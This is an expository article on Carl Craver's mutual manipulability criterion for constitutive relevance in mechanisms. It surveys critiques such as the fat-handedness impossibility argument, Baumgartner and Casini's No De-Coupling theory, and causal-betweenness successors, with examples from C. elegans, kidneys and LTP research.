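# Craver's mutual manipulability criterion for constitutive relevance in mechanisms

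## What the criterion says and how strong it is

The mutual manipulability criterion (MM) is a test for constitutive relevance, that is, for which parts of a system belong to the mechanism underlying something the system does. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, proposed it in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Roughly, a part belongs to the mechanism if changing the part changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does changes the part. Craver modelled the test on laboratory practice, in which neuroscientists damage or stimulate part of a nervous system and watch the animal, and also give the animal a task and record from that part. MM became the most popular account of constitutive relevance, but critics have attacked its coherence and its handling of parts that meet only one of its two conditions.

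Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, define a mechanism as a collection of entities whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. In their running example, the phenomenon, written ψ, is the roundworm *C. elegans* backing up when something touches its head. Two touch-sensitive neurons, ALML and ALMR, turn the touch into an electrical signal, which travels through intervening networks to motor neurons and then to muscles. The firing of any one of these neurons is a component activity, written φ. A mechanism is always the mechanism of some activity, such as the worm's reversing, and not of the worm as such.

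In a 1984 book on scientific explanation, Wesley Salmon distinguished two ways of explaining an event. An etiological explanation cites earlier causes, such as the evolution and development that gave the worm its reflex. A constitutive explanation describes what makes up the event. Most writers on mechanisms hold that the relation between an event and its components is not causal, because a cause and its effect must be separate events and the firing of ALML is part of the reversal. David Lewis's example was that speaking a whole sentence does not cause one to speak its first half.

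A constitutive explanation has to distinguish the parts of a system that belong to the mechanism for a phenomenon from those that don't. A worm has a gut, a skin and hundreds of neurons, and nearly all of them are present whenever it reverses, so presence alone can't show which ones are relevant. *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*, by Baumgartner and Casini, makes the same point with a moving car. The engine, transmission and turning wheels belong to the mechanism of its motion, but the ashtray and air conditioning do not, even though the engine also drives the air conditioning and the two therefore vary together. Being inside the car and changing in step with the relevant parts are both too weak as requirements. Parts that do belong to the mechanism are called constitutively relevant, and mutual manipulability (MM) was Craver's account of how to detect this relevance.

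### Ideal interventions and the text of MM

Craver took the main tool from James Woodward's theory of causation, published in 2003. On that theory a variable X causes a variable Y if and only if some possible ideal intervention on X would change Y while everything off the path between them stays fixed. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, lists what makes an intervention on X ideal with respect to Y:

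- the intervention alone accounts for the change in X;
- it does not change Y directly;
- it does not change any other variable that influences Y by a route outside X;
- it does not correlate with any other cause of Y that acts by such a route.

Suppose an experimenter passes current into a neuron through an electrode to find out whether the neuron's firing makes a muscle contract. If the current also leaks into the muscle, the intervention is not ideal, and a contraction does not show that the neuron's firing caused it. Schindler (2013) notes in *Mechanistic explanation* that Woodward requires only that an ideal intervention be logically possible, not that anyone be able to carry it out.

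MM carries this apparatus over from causes and effects to parts and wholes. Let S be the system and X one of its components. X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing if three conditions hold:

1. X is a part of S.
2. Under the conditions that matter to the explanation sought, some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing.
3. Under the same conditions, some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

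Craver then spells out the two manipulation clauses as counterfactuals:

- **CR1 (bottom-up):** if an ideal intervention sets φ to a value φ₁, then ψ takes the value f(φ₁).
- **CR2 (top-down):** if an ideal intervention sets ψ to a value ψ₁, then φ takes the value g(ψ₁).

The functions f and g can have almost any shape, but they cannot be constant, because clauses 2 and 3 require a change. Those clauses require only *some* change, so one successful manipulation in each direction is enough. The parthood clause applies to the entity X but not to its activity. Krickel thinks it plausible to add that the φ-ing must take place during the ψ-ing, which would exclude a neuron that is in the right place but fires at the wrong time. CR2 is the troublesome clause, because an ideal intervention on ψ with respect to φ would have to affect the part only through the whole, and several critics argue that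 no such intervention is possible.

### Three experiments on a worm

Craver and colleagues match the two counterfactuals to three kinds of experiment, and ALML serves for all of them.

In a bottom-up inhibitory experiment, the researcher removes or silences ALML, taps the worm's head and watches whether the worm reverses. If it doesn't, the neuron made a difference. In a bottom-up excitatory experiment, the researcher delivers current to ALML without tapping the head and watches whether the worm reverses. Both experiments test CR1. A top-down excitatory experiment tests CR2. The researcher taps the head to trigger the reversal and records from ALML while the worm reverses. In 2007 Craver called these three interference, stimulation and activation experiments. He set aside a fourth kind, in which one inhibits the behaviour of the whole and looks for changes in the parts, because neuroscientists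 rarely perform it. The 2021 paper treats the fourth kind as the control condition for the top-down experiment.

Testing in both directions helps avoid two different mistakes. With inhibitory experiments alone, we would count as relevant anything the worm needs to stay alive, since a dead worm does not reverse. With recordings alone, we would also count side effects of the tap that contribute nothing to the movement. A part that passes both tests is unlikely to be merely a condition for survival or a side effect. Readers of Craver's book disagree about what to conclude when a part passes only one.

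### Sufficient, or necessary as well?

Write R for "the part is constitutively relevant", B for "some bottom-up manipulation works" and T for "some top-down manipulation works". Everyone agrees that Craver asserts

(B and T) → R.

The disagreement concerns irrelevance. In the 2007 book Craver says that to establish irrelevance it suffices to show that one cannot manipulate the whole through the part *and* that one cannot manipulate the part through the whole. Craver and colleagues formalise this as

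(not-B and not-T) → not-R,

which is equivalent to R → (B or T). On this reading a part that passes one test and fails the other is undecided. Baumgartner and Casini took the irrelevance condition to be the stronger

not-(B and T) → not-R,

and this, added to the agreed sufficient condition, gives the biconditional R ↔ (B and T). A part that fails either test is then out. Both camps regard the text as plainly on their side. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, also give the biconditional, and say that the textual evidence clearly contradicts a sufficient-only reading. Craver and colleagues reply that Craver calls the condition sufficient in several places, writes "if" and never "if and only if", and offers counterexamples to its necessity.

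Craver and colleagues are right about the wording of the irrelevance condition. Craver's version requires both B and T to fail, while the critics' formula requires only one to fail. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reply that a sufficient condition for relevance and a sufficient condition for irrelevance together give a sufficient condition and a necessary condition for relevance. That is true, but the sufficient condition is "B and T", while the necessary condition is only "B or T". The criterion therefore doesn't settle cases where just one of B and T holds.

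Their better argument is based on how Craver uses the criterion. Giving a person a cognitive task changes blood flow in the brain, as scanners show, so T holds. Preventing the increase in blood flow does not stop the person from doing the task, so B fails. Craver concludes that the blood-flow changes are not part of the mechanism. The sufficient-only reading does not support this conclusion, because it leaves open whether something is relevant when T holds and B fails. The conclusion follows only if B is necessary for relevance.

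The same book contains the reverse case, which Schindler discusses at length. In word-stem completion, a subject sees a list of words and later completes them from their opening letters. Drastically changing the subject's heart rate would change the performance, so B holds. Completing word stems does not normally change the heart rate, so T fails. Craver again rules the part out, and this time the inference requires T to be necessary. Together, the two examples commit Craver to R → (B and T), which is how the critics read him.

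Yet Craver and colleagues also count some parts as components even though they fail one of the tests. One example is a kidney. Both kidneys normally regulate the concentration of the blood plasma, but either can do so alone, so removing one makes no detectable difference unless the system is under heavy load. Another is a bicycle's bottom bracket, the housing in which the spindle between the pedals turns. Without it, pedalling does not move the bicycle, but pedalling does not change the bracket, which does its job by staying as it is.

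| B | T | Sufficient-only reading | Biconditional reading | Cases, with the verdict their authors give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | relevant | relevant | ALML in the worm's reversal: in |
| yes | no | undecided | irrelevant | heart rate in word-stem completion: out; bottom bracket in cycling: in |
| no | yes | undecided | irrelevant | blood-flow increase in a cognitive task: out; one of two kidneys: in |
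| no | no | irrelevant | irrelevant | ashtray in a car's motion: out |

Each mixed row contains one part that belongs to the mechanism and one that doesn't, so no rule based only on B and T can give all of these verdicts. Something else must distinguish the kidney from the blood flow. A further experiment does this for the kidney, since removing the second kidney after the first would have a drastic effect. ALML may need a similar experiment, because a worm that has lost it still has ALMR. There is no obvious further experiment for the bracket and the heart. Both are standing conditions that the activity needs and does not alter, and including one but not the other looks like a decision about where the mechanism's boundary lies.

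The phrase "some change" is also a problem, because stopping blood flow altogether would end the task within seconds, even though preventing the *increase* in flow leaves the task intact. Read literally, clause 2 is therefore true of blood flow. Craver can exclude blood flow only if φ is the increase and the experimenter stays within the range of values that the task itself produces. The 2007 text does not state that restriction.

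The sufficient-only reading is safer, but it falls short of Craver's standard for a good constitutive explanation, which is that it describes all and only the relevant components. On this reading, MM excludes a part that fails both tests, such as the ashtray, but gives no grounds for excluding a part that fails just one, such as the blood-flow increase. Baumgartner and Casini insist that the criterion must separate constituents from non-constituents, and demarcation was indeed one of the book's announced aims. The biconditional would meet that aim if it classified parts correctly, but it wrongly excludes the kidney. It also makes exclusion hard to prove. As Baumgartner and Gebharter observe, one working manipulation in each direction establishes relevance, whereas irrelevance requires showing that no suitable intervention is possible. An experimenter can support that claim only inductively,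 or with a theoretical argument that rules the interventions out.

Ken Aizawa doubts that scientists rely on such pairs of experiments as much as this debate assumes. In *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies*, he remarks that people know that pistons are part of a car's driving mechanism, and that the fuzzy dice on the mirror are not, without having heard of a paired interlevel experiment. His historical cases are stronger evidence. In 1953 Horace Barlow proposed that certain ganglion cells in the retina underlie simultaneous contrast, the effect that makes a grey patch look darker on white than on black. Barlow had measured how such cells respond in frogs but had not tested the frogs' perception of the contrast. He inferred the link because the cells would explain the effect. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, working on the nerve impulse in 1952, could not directly measure the flow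 of sodium ions that they took to underlie the currents they recorded. This evidence counts against the idea that MM describes how neuroscientists generally find components, but it does not count against MM itself if MM is only a sufficient condition, since other evidence can also establish relevance.

### Parts, guests and organelles

Writers on mechanisms usually give the parthood clause a thin meaning, on which x is part of y if the region of space and time x occupies lies within the region y occupies. Bert Leuridan objected in 2012 that MM then counts the wrong things as constituents, and gave a counterexample from endosymbiosis, in which one organism lives inside another. Suppose a bacterium in an insect's cells supplies a nutrient the insect needs for growth, and the insect's growth alters the bacterium's output. The bacterium lies inside the insect and the two are mutually manipulable,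 so MM makes the bacterium's activity a constituent of the insect's growth. But one might equally say that the two organisms are acting on each other, which would be causation.

Biologists settle such cases by degree of integration rather than location. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria and now count as integral parts of the cells that house them. According to Gruber (2019), the usual criteria for distinguishing an organelle from a symbiont are genetic integration (genes have moved from the symbiont to the host's nucleus), cellular integration (the two cell cycles are synchronized) and metabolic integration. Gruber adds that the boundary is currently unclear, because biologists keep discovering systems with intermediate degrees of integration. This supports Leuridan insofar as containment is evidently the wrong test for being a part. But it also weakens the counterexample, because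 it is no longer obvious that a well-integrated symbiont isn't a part of its host.

A richer notion of parthood might repair the clause. Kaiser (2018), in *Individuating Part-Whole Relations in the Biological World*, requires a biological part to lie within the natural boundary of the whole and to be compositionally relevant. To be compositionally relevant, it must take part in a process that makes a necessary contribution to a condition minimally sufficient for some characteristic behaviour of the whole. Adopting this notion would not make MM circular, because a part can be relevant to one thing an organism does and not to another, and MM would still be needed to determine which. But the nutrient-supplying bacterium may well pass Kaiser's test if the insect cannot grow without it.

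Craver and colleagues instead dropped the parthood clause from the successor criterion they proposed in 2021. They say that if S is just a name for the collection of all and only the entities involved in the ψ-ing, then "X is part of S" is a tautology, as Leuridan had argued. This accepts the objection more than it answers it. The bacterium counts as part of S if it is involved in the ψ-ing, and the manipulation clauses alone must specify what involvement is.

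### Does the explanation run both ways?

Schindler objects that MM doesn't capture the direction of explanation, in which mechanisms explain phenomena and not the reverse. In an influential 2000 paper, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Craver secured this direction by saying that mechanisms *produce* phenomena, so that explanation follows production. MM replaces production with mutual dependence, and Craver says outright that all constitutive dependency relationships are bidirectional. If the worm's reversal depends on the neuron's firing and the firing depends equally on the reversal, the relation doesn't determine which explains the other.

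In an email that Schindler reports, Craver responded by accepting an "explanatory pluralism" on which phenomena may also explain mechanisms. Schindler looks for a response that concedes less and tries an analogy with the ideal gas law, PV = RT for one mole of gas. With the volume fixed, heating the gas explains a rise in pressure, and in another setting a change in pressure explains a change in temperature. Each particular explanation has a direction even though the law is symmetric. Schindler grants that this may work for two components on the same level. He denies that it carries over to parts and wholes, because even where CR2 holds it makes little sense to say that the reversal explains its own mechanism.

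Another reply appeals to parthood, which is asymmetric: if the neuron is part of the worm, the worm is not part of the neuron. Schindler objects that Craver cannot treat constitutive relations as both part-whole relations and symmetrical. But the definition survives this objection, because MM defines relevance by a conjunction, and conjoining an asymmetric relation with a symmetric one gives an asymmetric relation, just as "is a parent of and lives with" is asymmetric although "lives with" is not. Craver has to give up only his remark that the constitutive relation itself is symmetrical. The relation remains asymmetric without the parthood clause for entities, because Craver and colleagues still hold that the φ-ing is part of the ψ-ing. Schindler does have a point, though, since the direction now comes entirely from parthood and not from the manipulability clauses, which were the new idea.

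In 2021, Craver and colleagues adopted the reply that MM was only ever a rule of evidence. Evidence can come from both directions without the relation itself running both ways. Schindler had considered this reading and found it hard to square with a book about what makes an explanation good. He also argued that it makes MM redundant. On his view, whether the heart belongs to the mechanism of word-stem completion depends on what one contrasts the capacity with. The heart looks irrelevant if the contrast is with other cognitive performances, but relevant if the contrast is with having no cognitive capacity at all. Once the investigator has chosen the phenomenon, the remaining task is to find its causes, and the top-down test isn't needed for that.

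The first half of this seems right, and Craver agrees that verdicts depend on how one specifies the phenomenon, but the second half does not follow. Even if we fix the contrast as word-stem completion against other cognitive performances, a search for whatever affects the score will still turn up heart rate, because a terrified subject completes fewer stems. We rule heart rate out by observing that it does not change when the subject starts the task, which is a top-down experiment.

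## Can one intervene on a whole apart from its parts?

CR2, the top-down clause of MM, requires an ideal intervention on the worm's reversal that changes the firing of ALML only by way of the reversal. Tapping the worm's head does not qualify, because the tap does not act on ALML through the reversal. It makes ALML fire, and the firing helps to make the worm reverse. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that no possible intervention meets the requirement.

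### The impossibility argument

The argument has four premises:

1. MM requires an ideal intervention on ψ with respect to φ, in the sense Woodward defined in 2003, under which φ changes.
2. ψ supervenes on its constituents, which means that ψ cannot change unless at least one of them changes. (The reverse does not hold. A neuron can fire slightly differently while the worm reverses exactly as before.)
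3. ψ and its constituents do not cause one another.
4. If changing a variable I changes another variable, with the relevant background fixed, then I causes that other variable. This is the core of Woodward's theory.

Now suppose that some I changes ψ. By premise 2 a constituent φ changes too, and by premise 4 I causes both. There are three ways to draw the arrows:

- **I → ψ → φ.** CR2 needs this diagram, but its second arrow makes the whole a cause of its part, which premise 3 rules out.
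- **I → φ → ψ.** Here the part causes the whole, which premise 3 also rules out. In any case, I would be an intervention on the part.
- **ψ ← I → φ.** I is a common cause of the whole and the part. This fits premise 3, but I reaches φ by a separate route, so it is not an ideal intervention on ψ.

The intervention I might instead change ψ through another constituent and leave φ unchanged. It could then be ideal with respect to φ, but it would not satisfy CR2, which requires φ to change.

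Baumgartner and Gebharter's example is the Mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The touch releases potassium ions in cells at the base of the leaf, the pressure in those cells drops, and their tissue collapses. On their analysis, the touch is a common cause of the folding and the potassium release, as is anything else that could make the leaf fold. An intervention that also affects a second variable by a separate route is called fat-handed.

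The proof covers only top-down interventions, and Baumgartner and Gebharter allow that ideal interventions on a part are possible when the whole doesn't change. But CR1 requires the whole to change. If current through an electrode changes both ALML's firing and the reversal, and neither causes the other, then the current is also a common cause. The premises therefore rule out both halves of MM.

If we keep premise 3 and read MM as a biconditional, nothing is ever constitutively relevant to anything. Baumgartner and Casini add that if MM states only a sufficient condition, it is vacuous, because nothing could satisfy it. Under Craver's separate condition for irrelevance, every part counts as irrelevant, because the premises imply that manipulation fails in both directions for every part.

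If we give up premise 3 instead, we can use the first two diagrams, and ideal interventions become possible. But constitution then becomes two-way causation between a whole and each of its parts, as Leuridan argued in 2012. The resulting causal loops would be strange, because influence would pass instantly between a thing and something inside it. Most mechanists won't accept this.

Felipe Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, found the same conflict and described it as an inconsistent triad, in which Woodward's theory of causation, MM, and the arguments against causation between levels cannot all be true as they stand. Romero also proposed understanding experiments that cross levels as fat-handed interventions.

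### Which premise is wrong?

Premise 3 usually rests on Lewis's rule that a cause and its effect must not overlap. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, doubts that the rule applies. Lewis was writing about parts in the strict logical sense, where the existence of the parts guarantees the existence of the whole. The atoms of a molecule are not parts in that sense, because they don't form a molecule unless they are bonded. Kistler leaves open whether parts can cause their wholes, but for the sake of discussion keeps the usual view that they can't.

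Gualtiero Piccinini objected to the argument in *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* (2017), a post on the Brains blog. Scientists perform mutual manipulations all the time, Piccinini wrote, so an argument that such manipulations are impossible must contain a mistake. He thought the mistake was the claim that there are two causal paths. If I push a cart full of groceries, I give one push. The correct diagram has a causal arrow from me to the cart-with-groceries and a link of constitution from there to the groceries, a mixed path that the list of three leaves out. Piccinini also held that Craver had defined his own notion of an ideal intervention, which does not forbid changing whole and part together.

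Baumgartner replied in the comments that Craver's definition contains the same ban on side routes as Woodward's. Causal modellers define a path as an ordered list of variables, so (I, ψ) and (I, φ) are different paths whenever ψ and φ are different variables. Adding a constitution link to the diagram does not remove the second causal path, because Woodward's theory still implies that I causes φ. This seems right as a matter of definition. Baumgartner's handling of the cart is less convincing, because he treated the cart and the groceries as separate things, one pushing the other, whereas Piccinini's example concerned the cart *including* its groceries.

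Woodward also rejects how his theory is used in the argument. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022) he argues that an intervention on an upper-level variable need not leave its lower-level realisers unchanged. If interventions had to meet that condition, upper-level variables could never cause anything. He also denies that ψ and φ are two effects of a common cause, because one should be able to set such effects independently. For example, low air pressure causes both a storm and a falling barometer, and we can hold the barometer's needle still while the storm arrives. The worm, however, cannot reverse while everything in it is held still. Baumgartner and Casini reply that the label does not matter, and that anyone who dislikes "common cause" may say "two-path cause" instead.

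That reply succeeds against anyone who keeps the 2003 definition, which bans the second path whatever we call it, but it doesn't address the reason for the ban. We exclude side routes so that we can tell whether X or something else changed Y, and it makes little sense to ask what the reversal contributes apart from everything that makes it up. So the argument shows that the 2003 definition does not suit wholes and parts. This result is serious because Craver built MM on that definition, but it doesn't rule out a version of MM that uses a weaker kind of intervention. Romero took a similar view in the same discussion, writing that he was targeting one way of formalising MM and that MM's insight about evidence was worth keeping.

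### Relaxing the definition of an intervention

Woodward had already proposed a weaker notion of intervention in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011). As Baumgartner and Gebharter reconstruct it, a cause of ψ still counts as an intervention on ψ with respect to φ if its other routes to φ run through the variables on which ψ supervenes, so the tap on the head qualifies.

This makes too many relations causal. Woodward defines causation in terms of interventions, so if the tap is an intervention on the reversal and ALML's firing changes, the reversal causes the firing. A bottom-up experiment shows in the same way that the firing causes the reversal. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore add the condition that X causes Y only if some intervention changes X at one time and Y at a strictly later time. They hold that a whole and its parts always change over overlapping periods, so neither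 causes the other. With this condition, MM is consistent and constitution stays distinct from causation.

But mutual manipulability no longer provides evidence of constitution. In one model of the Mimosa, the cellular events constitute the folding. In another they do not, and the events and the folding vary together only because every intervention acts on both. Both models predict the same correlations under the same interventions, so a successful pair of top-down and bottom-up experiments can't favour one over the other.

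Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2020) point out a further problem in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*. The relaxed definition permits a second route only if it runs through ψ's supervenience base. An experimenter must therefore know whether ALML's firing belongs to that base before knowing whether the tap is a permissible intervention, but the experimenter was supposed to use MM to find that out.

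Baumgartner and Gebharter propose the fat-handedness criterion to supply the missing evidence. A set of parts satisfies it if every intervention on ψ, in the relaxed sense, is a common cause of ψ and at least one member of the set. Suppose we find one cause of the leaf's folding that also acts on the potassium, another that also acts on the pressure, and a third that also acts on the tissue, but after much searching we find no cause of the folding that affects none of the three. Such a cause could not exist if the cells constitute the folding, whereas we would expect to find one eventually if the folding and the cellular events were merely two effects of common causes. The evidence for constitution is therefore the repeated failure to find such a cause, and a later experiment can always overturn the conclusion.

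### No De-Coupling

Baumgartner and Casini turned this idea into a theory of constitution in 2017. MM made constitution depend on the possibility of ideal interventions on the whole with respect to its parts. Their No De-Coupling theory (NDC) makes it depend on the impossibility of such interventions. An activity φ₁ is constitutively relevant to ψ if and only if there is a set of variables V, containing ψ and a smaller set Φ to which φ₁ belongs, that meets four conditions:

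- **Parthood:** whenever the activities in Φ occur together, they are a spatiotemporal part of an occurrence of ψ.
- **Coupling:** any variable in V that causes ψ also causes, by a separate path, one or more members of Φ.
- **Minimality:** removing any member from Φ would break Coupling.
- **No De-Coupling:** Coupling continues to hold however we expand V.

Minimality excludes unnecessary members from the set. If a set of neurons satisfies Coupling, it still does when the worm's skin is added, because Coupling requires only that each cause of ψ reach *some* member of the set.

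The inference is abductive, meaning that it goes from evidence to the best explanation of it. A purely causal model can reproduce every correlation we observe between ψ and Φ, but it can't explain why nobody manages to change ψ without changing something in Φ, whereas constitution can. No single experiment is conclusive, and negative conclusions are no more certain than positive ones. Finding a cause that changes ψ without changing anything in Φ shows that Φ is the wrong set, but a particular member of Φ might still belong to another set that passes the test.

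The kidneys illustrate the advantage of testing sets, as NDC does. Each kidney fails the bottom-up test on its own because the other keeps regulating the blood. Baumgartner and Casini count both kidneys as constituents because each belongs to some minimal set that nothing can de-couple from the regulation, though the sets may differ. Suppose, leaving aside the rest of the mechanism, that a drug acts only on the right kidney. If the drug can change the regulation when the left kidney is out of action, it is a cause that bypasses the left kidney, so the left kidney alone is not a coupled set. The two kidneys together are a coupled set, and neither can be dropped from it. If instead every cause of the regulation affects both kidneys, each kidney forms a minimal set by itself.

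NDC also implies that the bicycle's bottom bracket is not a constituent of the bicycle's movement, contrary to Craver and colleagues. The bracket does not change when the cyclist pedals, so it shares no common causes with the movement. The increase in blood flow during a cognitive task is harder to exclude, because anything that starts the task normally increases the flow too. To exclude it, we would need a cause of the performance that leaves the flow unchanged, such as presenting the task together with a drug that blocks the response of the blood vessels.

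### MM and NDC in the memory laboratory

In *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, Şerban and Holm compare MM and NDC as descriptions of research on long-term potentiation (LTP), one of Craver's leading examples. LTP is a lasting increase in the efficiency of synapses after rapid stimulation, and many neuroscientists have considered it part of the mechanism of memory.

The experiments have given conflicting answers. In 1986 Richard Morris and colleagues found that AP5, a drug that blocks a receptor needed for long-term potentiation (LTP), also impaired rats' learning of a water maze. But a 1995 study found that rats already trained in one maze could learn another under AP5, although the drug still blocked LTP. Other researchers stimulated the hippocampus until its synapses could not strengthen further, which should prevent new learning. A 1989 study found that it did, but a 1993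 study found that the animals with more LTP learned better. Mice bred without genes needed for LTP failed to learn in some studies and learned normally in others.

Şerban and Holm conclude that NDC describes this research better than MM. MM implies that one successful experiment in each direction establishes constitution, yet neuroscientists went on testing after they had found stable correlations. Under NDC, continued testing is to be expected, because each experiment is another attempt to separate LTP from learning. NDC also explains why sceptics gave so much weight to results in which animals learned without LTP. Şerban and Holm add that top-down experiments, which MM requires, are surprisingly scarce in this field.

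MM can accommodate much of the same history, which weakens the case for NDC. If an animal learns while a drug blocks LTP, MM can treat the result as a failed bottom-up inhibitory experiment. Şerban and Holm attribute neuroscientists' hesitation to a kind of underdetermination peculiar to constitutive claims, but contradictory results would make anyone hesitate over an ordinary causal claim too. The scarcity of top-down experiments counts against MM as a description of practice, but NDC also requires experiments that vary the causes of learning and record what happens to LTP.

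Alexander Gebharter's *Uncovering Constitutive Relevance Relations in Mechanisms* (2017) proposes another method, based on causal Bayes nets, which are diagrams of arrows combined with probabilities. Search algorithms reconstruct the arrows from patterns of statistical dependence and independence in data. Gebharter modified one of these algorithms to also detect constitution, reasoning that under certain conditions constitution behaves formally like direct causation. The method needs no interventions, but as Şerban and Holm point out, someone would have to show that the relations neurobiologists study meet the algorithm's formal conditions.

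### Touching one thing on each level

Under NDC, no single experiment can establish constitution. Baumgartner and colleagues tried to improve on this by restricting fat-handed interventions. Their example is an amplifier with two transistors in series, where ψ is the overall gain. Applying a voltage changes the gain and, slightly later, warms the heat sink on the first transistor as an effect of that transistor's activity, but the heat sink plays no part in the amplification. A hammer blow might smash both the first transistor and a disconnected heat sink beside it, changing the gain and the heat sink's behaviour together, although this heat sink is also irrelevant. We can exclude the warm heat sink by requiring the changes to be simultaneous, and the smashed one by requiring the intervention to act on only one part.

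An intervention I on a part's activity φ is *horizontally surgical* with respect to ψ if:

1. I causes φ;
2. any changes that I causes in φ and ψ are simultaneous;
3. I directly causes at most one behaviour on every level below ψ's.

An intervention I may affect the whole's behaviour ψ, a part's behaviour φ and something inside φ, since these lie on different levels, but it must not directly affect two behaviours on the same level.

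Baumgartner and colleagues prove that if such an intervention changes both φ and ψ, then φ is a constituent of ψ. They assume that every change in a phenomenon goes along with a simultaneous change in some constituent on every lower level, and that simultaneous changes do not cause one another. Suppose φ were not a constituent of ψ. Then some constituent φ′, on the same level as φ, must have changed at the same moment as ψ, and therefore at the same moment as φ. Since neither of the changes in φ and φ′ caused the other, the intervention I must have caused them by separate routes, which violates condition 3.

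The proof is valid, and with it one experiment seems able to establish what NDC could only approach through an endless search. But the experimenter has to know that the intervention directly affected nothing else on that level or any lower level, as condition 3 requires. That is another claim that something does not exist, and the evidence for it is again inductive.

Kistler raises three objections, of which the first seems the weakest. It holds that many mechanisms are chains, and that an intervention at the start of the worm's reversal directly changes only the first link, so the criterion could never identify the later ones. The objection assumes that the intervention must come at the start, which the definition does not require. An experimenter could put an electrode into a motor neuron near the end of the chain. It is still unclear, though, what it would mean for the reversal to change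 simultaneously with that neuron when a single variable ψ covers the whole episode.

The objection from parallel activities is much harder to answer. Several neurons respond at once to a harsh touch on the worm's head, so the touch violates condition 3. A more precise tool doesn't solve the problem, because condition 3 applies to every lower level. Even current delivered to one neuron changes the shape of many channel proteins in its membrane at once. One could treat all the channels as a single component with a single behaviour, but then the verdict would depend on how the experimenter groups the parts.

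Kistler's remaining objection is that neuroscientists don't run experiments of this kind. They change one thing and measure another a little later. For example, someone taps the worm, records from ALML and then watches the worm move. The delay suggests that such experiments track causes and effects, which is the starting point for the proposal that constitutive relevance is causal betweenness.

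## Constitutive relevance as a place on a causal path

The impossibility argument represents the worm's reversal by a single variable, ψ, and holds that no one could change ψ without also changing the reversal's parts by another route. But the tap, ALML's firing and the worm's movement happen one after another. If we give each its own variable, the experiment no longer requires a whole to act on its own part.

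### Splitting the phenomenon

Harinen (2014), in *Mutual manipulability and causal inbetweenness*, replaces ψ with two variables, ψin for the conditions that start the phenomenon and ψout for the conditions that end it. In a bicycle's brakes, for example, ψin is whether the rider squeezes the lever, φ is whether the cable slides in its housing, and ψout is whether the pads press against the rim. The experimenter squeezes the lever and watches the cable in the top-down experiment, and pulls the cable and watches the pads in the bottom-up one. Craver had already suggested something similar in his book, where he writes that one intervenes on a system's behaviour by providing the conditions under which the system regularly behaves that way.

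Harinen still needs Woodward's relaxed notion of an intervention, because squeezing the lever also changes whatever the squeezing consists of. With a single ψ, that notion implied that a whole and its parts cause each other simultaneously. With two variables, this problem doesn't arise, because the squeeze moves the cable and the cable then moves the pads. Harinen accepts that constitutive relations can be causal, so on this view Leuridan's bacterium, which influences its host's growth and responds to it, isn't a counterexample.

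Krickel instead divides the phenomenon into temporal parts. Consider a mouse in a water maze, swimming through cloudy water until it finds a hidden platform. The experimenter puts it in at t₁, it turns left at t₂, its hippocampus generates a spatial map at t₃, and it reaches the platform at t₄. The turn and the arrival are things the whole mouse does, but neither coincides with the hippocampal activity at t₃. The turn can therefore cause that activity, and the activity can cause the arrival. Krickel counts X's φ-ing as constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing if and only if:

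- the φ-ing is a spatial part of the ψ-ing, meaning that X lies within S and acts while S acts;
- some temporal part of the ψ-ing causes the φ-ing;
- the φ-ing causes some temporal part of the ψ-ing.

The mouse's stomach may also be active at t₃, but normally it meets neither causal condition.

Harinen and Krickel agree that manipulability is causal but disagree about constitution. Krickel holds that constitutive relevance is non-causal, because the hippocampal activity is part of the whole swim and causes only a later stretch of it. Krickel also defines relevance for particular events and reaches general claims by comparing many similar animals. This definition has the odd consequence, which Krickel accepts, that a mechanism can include things that only interfere with the behavior. If one mouse has a weak stomach that growls whenever the mouse moves fast, and the growling disturbs its movements,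 then the growling is constitutively relevant to that mouse's moving.

### Matched interlevel experiments

Craver and colleagues adopted the three-variable picture in 2021. In their version ψin and ψout lie outside the mechanism and mark its two ends, and the ψ-ing is the whole process that runs between them. To the three arrow diagrams of the impossibility argument they add a fourth:

I → ψin → … → φ → … → ψout

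Their successor to MM, matched interlevel experiments (MIE), lists four conditions that together suffice to establish that φ is constitutively relevant:

- CR1i (inhibition): when an experimenter brings about ψin while preventing or inhibiting φ, ψout changes or fails to occur.
- CR1e (excitation): when an experimenter stimulates φ, ψout occurs.
- CR2* (top-down): when an experimenter brings about ψin and ψout follows, φ occurs too.
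- Matching: the φ-ing in the bottom-up experiments is of the same kind as the φ-ing in the top-down experiment, and the two fall within overlapping ranges of values.

Matching is needed because two causal links can each hold without forming a single causal path. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes ALML fire faster. Extreme stimulation of ALML is toxic and can kill the neuron. The firing rate can therefore determine whether the neuron survives, but a touch with a hair cannot kill it, because the touch never drives the rate high enough. (Strictly, this case does not satisfy CR2* either, since the neuron's death never follows the touch.) Activities can also differ in kind even when both could be called "activation". A tap might make a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, while an experimenter makes the worm turn by driving the same neuron with a steady train of pulses at 80 Hz.

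Craver and colleagues concede that they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind or when their ranges overlap enough. But Matching still excludes experiments that stop blood flow altogether during a cognitive task, which MM did not.

MIE is a rule of evidence for constitutive relevance. Craver and colleagues combine it with the thesis that constitutive relevance *is* causal betweenness. Hans Reichenbach defined this relation in 1956 in terms of probabilities. Roughly, B is causally between A and C if C is more likely given B than given A (P(C|B) > P(C|A)) and, once B has occurred, A makes no further difference to C's probability (P(C|A and B) = P(C|B)). Salmon objected that when a football goes into the goal off the referee's head, the deflection lies between the shot and the goal even if it made a goal less likely. Craver and colleagues side with Salmon and require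 a continuous process in which each event helps to produce the next, though they leave open what production is.

### The kidney and the bottom bracket

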